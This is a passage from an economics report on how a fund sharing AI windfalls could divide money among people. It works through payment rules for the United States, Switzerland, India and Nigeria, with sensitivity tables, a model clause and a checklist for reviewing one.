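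A fund that pays governments for each estimated resident would overpay countries whose populations are overcounted. If Nigeria's true population were 10% lower than the estimate, its government would collect $2.4 billion too much in the four-country example. Governments also have some influence over population counts. Nigeria's regions fought over the 1962 census because it affected their seats in parliament and their revenue. The government threw out the results and held another count. Using the United Nations' population estimates, which cover every country by similar methods, makes manipulation harder but not impossible, because those estimates draw on national data.

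An overcount does much less harm if the fund pays individuals who claim their share. People who don't exist can't easily collect, so the fund can add the unclaimed money to the next year's payments. An undercount is harder to handle because the fund runs short if more people claim than the formula counted. To prevent this, the fund needs a reserve or has to base each year's payment on the number of people registered.

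Paying only adults would raise each payment by 48%, because Bothe and colleagues count 8.29 billion people in 2026 and 5.60 billion adults. It would also move money from countries with a larger share of children to those with a smaller share. About half of Nigerians are under 18, compared with roughly 30% of Indians, 22% of Americans and 18% of Swiss residents. If the four-country fund of $207.9 billion paid only adults, each would get about $145. Nigeria's total would fall from $24.0 billion to $17.4 billion, and the United States' total would rise from $35.0 billion to $39.5 billion.

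Alaska pays children the full dividend, which a parent or guardian claims. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians holds children's payments in trust until they grow up. Both methods treat a child as an equal claimant, and an argument from common inheritance gives no reason to leave children out. Paying parents helps poor families now, while a trust protects the child's share if the parents would spend the money badly. In a country with high inflation or weak courts, a trust could be worth little by the time the child turns 18.

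A different question is whether to count migrants where they live or where they hold citizenship. More than 300 million people live outside the country where they were born, and in Qatar roughly nine residents in ten are foreigners. A fund that paid governments by resident population would give Qatar money for Nepali building workers, and nothing would oblige Qatar to pass it on. Counting citizens would send the money to Nepal's government, though the workers might not receive it there either.

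Even with direct payments, the rule has to specify which country's weight applies to someone who moves. If the weight depends on residence, an Indian who moved to Zurich would have her payment rise from $62 to $340 under the equal-purchasing-power rule. Under a needs-weighted rule with national averages, her payment would fall by nearly 98% at η = 1, because the formula would assign her the average Swiss income, even if she worked as an office cleaner. The equal-dollar rule avoids both problems and only requires a check that people don't register twice.

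Some people are not on any official list. The UN refugee agency counts about 4.4 million stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, and believes the real number is higher. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people lack official identification. A rule that works through states can also leave out whole populations. The United States has never joined the seabed convention, so its 350 million people are outside a formula meant to benefit all humanity, and Taiwan, with 23 million people, has no seat at the United Nations.

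### Governments or individuals

The seabed formulas, SDRs, IDA and the Global Justice Fund all send money to governments, so a per-person formula sets only how much each government receives. The finance ministry decides what reaches residents, and it may use the money to replace spending it had already planned. In the equal-dollar example, Nigeria would receive $24 billion, about two-thirds of its 2025 federal budget. Relying on so much outside money could change how a country is governed, because its government would have less need to persuade citizens to pay tax.

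Paying individuals partly avoids this, but a government can still tax the payments or cut its own benefits in response. Individual payments also cost more to organise. GiveDirectly reached poor households in Kenya through a mobile money service that most people there already used, but a worldwide fund would have to operate in places with no such service and under governments that refuse to cooperate.

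There is also a case for public spending, because a clinic, a vaccination campaign or a power line can be worth more to a village than the cash it costs, and no single household would buy one. The Global Justice Fund attaches conditions to its dividends for this reason. But someone has to enforce the conditions, and the only real sanction against a government that misspends the money is to stop paying, which punishes its residents.

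If the founders share AI windfalls because each person owns part of what AI produces, the fund should pay a government only when the owner agrees or can't be reached. Shares that the fund can't deliver could stay in an account in the owners' names for a fixed number of years. A government that keeps the fund out would then gain no money by doing so, and its residents would get their shares later instead of losing them.

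## One fund divided under each rule, and how to check a clause

The four-country fund holds $207.9 billion for 2,079 million people in the United States, Switzerland, India and Nigeria. It can pay each of them $100, or give each a basket of goods worth $293 at American prices. Three other rules divide the same money differently, with output per person again standing in for income:

- Equal percentage gain raises every income by the same percentage, which is what "equal benefit" means at η = 1.
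- The inverse-of-income rule is the needs-weighted rule at η = 1.
- Filling up from the bottom pays the countries with the lowest average incomes first.

| Rule | For each person | United States | Switzerland | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dollars | Payment | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| | What it buys at US prices | $100 | $86 | $476 | $625 |
| | Rise in income | 0.11% | 0.08% | 3.7% | 6.3% |
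| Equal purchasing power | Payment | $293 | $340 | $62 | $47 |
| | What it buys at US prices | $293 | $293 | $293 | $293 |
| | Rise in income | 0.32% | 0.27% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Equal percentage gain | Payment | $508 | $688 | $15 | $9 |
| | What it buys at US prices | $508 | $593 | $70 | $55 |
| | Rise in income | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Inverse of income | Payment | $3 | $2 | $110 | $185 |
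| | What it buys at US prices | $3 | $2 | $522 | $1,157 |
| | Rise in income | 0.003% | 0.002% | 4.1% | 11.6% |
| Filling up from the bottom | Payment | $0 | $0 | $0 | $866 |
| | What it buys at US prices | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5,414 |
| | Rise in income | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54% |

Supporters of the first three rules could all use the word "equal", yet an Indian would get $100, $62 or $15.

The arithmetic for Nigeria runs as follows:

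1. Equal dollars: the $100 payment buys 100 / 0.16 = $625 worth of goods and adds 100 / 1,600 = 6.25% to the average income.
2. Equal purchasing power: the $293 basket costs 293 × 0.16 = $47 in Nigeria, which is 2.9% of the average income.
3. Equal percentage gain: the four countries' incomes add up to $38.06 trillion. The fund is 0.546% of that, and 0.546% of $1,600 is $8.74.
4. Inverse of income: each country's population divided by its average income gives 3,763 for the United States, 71 for Switzerland, 548,148 for India and 150,000 for Nigeria, or 701,983 in all. $207.9 billion divided by 701,983 is about 296,160, and dividing that by $1,600 gives $185.
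5. Filling up from the bottom: Nigeria has the lowest income. Raising 240 million people by $1,100 each, to India's $2,700, would cost $264 billion. The fund can't afford that, so each Nigerian gets $207.9 billion / 240 million = $866.

At η = 1, the total gain in well-being is equivalent to doubling the incomes of 16 million people under equal percentage gains, 60 million under equal purchasing power, 99 million under equal dollars, 123 million under the inverse-of-income rule and 150 million under filling up.

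The last rule therefore does the most good in theory, but it would be very hard to defend in India. The average Nigerian would have $2,466 a year, which buys $15,400 worth of goods in Nigeria, while the average Indian's $2,700 buys about $12,900 worth in India. Indians would get nothing until the fund passed $264 billion, and then 86 cents of each extra dollar. Like any rule based on national averages, it also doesn't account for the many Indians who are poorer than the average Nigerian.

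### Which rules move when the data change

Each test below changes one number and leaves the others alone. The cells show the payment to an Indian, then to a Nigerian.

| Rule | Original data | India's price level 10% higher | India's price level 20% higher | η = 1.5 | Naira 30% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dollars | $100, $100 | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Equal purchasing power | $62, $47 | $65, $45 | $68, $43 | Same | $63, $33 |
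| Equal percentage gain | $15, $9 | Same | Same | Same | $15, $6 |
| Inverse of income | $110, $185 | Same | Same | $107, $205 | $100, $242 |
| Filling up from the bottom | $0, $866 | Same | Same | $0.03, $866 | $0, $866 |

Only the equal-purchasing-power rule depends on India's price level. Raising the price level figure by 10% raises each Indian's payment by 5% and cuts everyone else's by 4%, which moves $4.9 billion to India. Raising it by 20% moves $9.4 billion. If the figure were 20% too low, each Indian's payment would be 12% smaller.

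Raising η to 1.5 affects the inverse-of-income rule less than the change in weights suggests. A Nigerian's weight relative to an American's rises from 58 to 177, but India and Nigeria already receive over 99% of the money, so the change mostly lowers the American's payment, from $3.18 to $1.15. A Nigerian gains 11% and an Indian loses 2%. Under filling up, Indians start to receive money just as the fund runs out, and each gets 3 cents. At η = 2, filling up would give an Indian about $16 and a Nigerian $770.

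A promise of equal gains in well-being depends on η, unlike the equal-percentage rule. At η = 1.5, an Indian would receive about $6 and a Nigerian about $3 under that promise.

In the last test, each naira buys 30% fewer dollars while wages and prices in naira stay the same. Nigeria's average income falls from $1,600 to $1,120 and its price level from 0.16 to 0.112. The equal-purchasing-power payment falls by 29% in dollars but buys slightly more in Nigeria than before. The inverse-of-income payment rises by 31% in dollars. Because each dollar also buys more naira, a Nigerian can buy 87% more with this payment, although her wages buy as much as before.

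A 30% fall is small by recent standards. *Nigeria* (2026), a study by the French development agency AFD, puts the country's output per person at $2,893 in 2022 and $1,084 in 2024. The economy grew by 3.4% in 2024, according to the business school IMD (2025), so the drop in dollar terms came from the weaker currency.

| Nigerian income figure in the formula | Inverse of income: payment to a Nigerian | Filling up: payment to a Nigerian |
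|---|---|---|
| $2,893 (AFD, 2022) | $113 | $0 |
| $1,600 (the figure used above) | $185 | $866 |
| $1,084 (AFD, 2024) | $248 | $866 |
| $824 (from IMD's totals, 2024) | $299 | $866 |

With the 2022 figure, Nigeria looks richer than India, so filling up would send $140 to every Indian and nothing to Nigerians. The last two rows describe the same year, but IMD's figure for Nigeria's output is a quarter lower than AFD's, probably because Nigeria revised its national accounts in July 2025, after IMD had collected its data. For needs-weighted rules, the year and version of the income figures matter more than an error in prices or a disagreement about η.

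### A model clause

The clause below pays half the money in equal dollars, as a return on a common inheritance, and half by need, with η at 1.25. The dates, the $500 floor and the time limits are placeholders.

1. **Unit.** Each year the Fund divides its money into two equal halves. It pays Half A as the same number of US dollars to every recipient. It divides Half B among recipients in proportion to their weights. A weight is p^0.25 × y^(−1.25), where p is the price level and y the average income of the recipient's country.
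2. **Recipients.** Every living person who has registered by 30 June holds one claim, whatever their age or citizenship. A parent or guardian collects a child's payment. Each person has the weight of the country where they lived for most of the previous calendar year. Where a government prevents registration, the Fund reserves shares for the whole population, as the United Nations estimates it, for ten years.
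3. **Income.** y is GNI per capita in US dollars by the Atlas method, from the World Bank table current on 1 September. The Fund treats any figure below $500 as $500.
4. **Prices.** p is the World Bank's PPP for household consumption (series PA.NUS.PRVT.PP) divided by its exchange rate for the same year (series PA.NUS.ATLS). The Fund uses the latest year available on 1 September.
5. **Currency and date.** The Fund calculates payments in US dollars on 1 October and pays them by 31 October, in local currency, at the bank rate on the day of payment. If that rate gives recipients over 5% less than the parallel market would, the Fund pays into accounts in US dollars.
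6. **Revisions.** The Fund publishes a copy of the data it used. Later revisions change later payments only, and nobody may reopen a past payment because of them.
7. **Missing data.** If a country has no current y, the Fund uses the last published figure. If it has no p, the Fund uses the average for the three countries in its region with the closest incomes. If six years pass without PPPs from a new price survey, the weight becomes 1/y for every country.

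In the four-country example, this clause pays an American and a Swiss resident $51 each, an Indian $104 and a Nigerian $147. If the founders wanted Half A to be equal in goods, they could divide it in proportion to p. An American would then get $147 and a Nigerian $121.

The last fallback works because prices drop out of the formula at η = 1. It would protect the fund if the ICP ran out of money, and payments would change little. A Nigerian would get $143 and an Indian $105.

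Payments under the clause are also fairly steady under the same tests. A 20% higher price level in India raises an Indian's payment by less than 1% and cuts a Nigerian's by 2%. The weaker naira has more effect, raising a Nigerian's payment from $147 to $177 once the data fully reflect it. The Atlas method spreads that rise over three years. In the first year, Nigeria's measured income would fall by 12.5% instead of 30%.

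A series code identifies a price series more reliably than its title, because titles change. In February 2026, Our World in Data listed the household series as *PPP conversion factor, private consumption (LCU per international $)* (2026), where LCU stands for local currency units. The World Bank now calls it "PPP conversion factor, households and NPISHs Final consumption expenditure". The word "consumption" alone would not identify it either, because the ICP now publishes 45 spending headings, including a new one for total consumption, according to the United Nations. A drafter looking for a ready-made price level may also pick the Our World in Data series PA.NUS.PPPC.RF, which covers all of GDP, not only household consumption.

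The two kinds of PPP also diverge between surveys. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) explains that, outside Europe and the OECD, the Bank updates household PPPs with consumer prices and GDP PPPs with the broader price measure in the national accounts. "Official national statistics" would also be the wrong description of the source, because governments supply the prices but the PPPs are not part of their official figures.

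### Checking someone else's clause

The quickest check is to give two people the clause and the data and ask each to work out the payment for Lagos. If their answers differ, the table should help you find the reason.

| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| What is equal | "Equal shares" or "equal benefit" with no unit |
| Who holds a claim | No rule for children, migrants or people without documents |
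| Who collects the money | Governments, with no duty to pass it on |
| Price data | "Adjusted for PPP" with no source, series or year |
| Kind of spending | A PPP for GDP in a formula for household payments |
| Exchange rate | No date, or the official rate with no exception |
| Income measure | PPP incomes in place of dollar incomes |
| Income scale | Thresholds at which payments jump |
| Size of country | A total claim that rises when a country splits |
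| Inequality aversion | A reference to a government's current value |
| Revisions | No date on which the figures become final |
| Missing data | No fallback, or one left to the board's discretion |
| Money to be shared | "Net proceeds" with no list of deductions |
| Worked example | Payments that the formula doesn't reproduce |

Dividing the fund in inverse proportion to PPP income is a mistake that is easy to miss, because PPP looks like the more careful measure. In the four-country example, it would pay a Nigerian $145 instead of $185, and an American $16 instead of $3.

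Crossing an income threshold can harm a country. Each July the World Bank sorts countries into income groups, and in 2026 Jordan moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group. Its average income had risen from $4,430 to $5,260, above the $4,636 threshold, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status*. Much of the rise came from a change in measurement rather than growth. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes the move to a revision of the national accounts, which found the economy to be nearly 10% larger than earlier estimates.

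If a fund paid $200 to each person in lower-middle-income countries and $100 to each person in the group above, Jordanians would lose half their payment because their country moved into the higher group. Under the inverse-of-income rule, they would lose about 16%. Sri Lankans would also lose $100 each, although their country's average income passed the threshold by only about $35.

Togo left the low-income group because its 2022 census led statisticians to cut the population estimate by 11.7%, and the same national income divided among fewer people gives a higher average. If a fund paid governments in proportion to population and in inverse proportion to average income, this correction would reduce Togo's claim by 22%, because the country has fewer people and each of them appears richer. A government that overstated its population by 10% would raise its claim by 21%. A clause that weights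 by income should therefore require the fund to pay registered individuals or to use population figures from a source that the government doesn't control.
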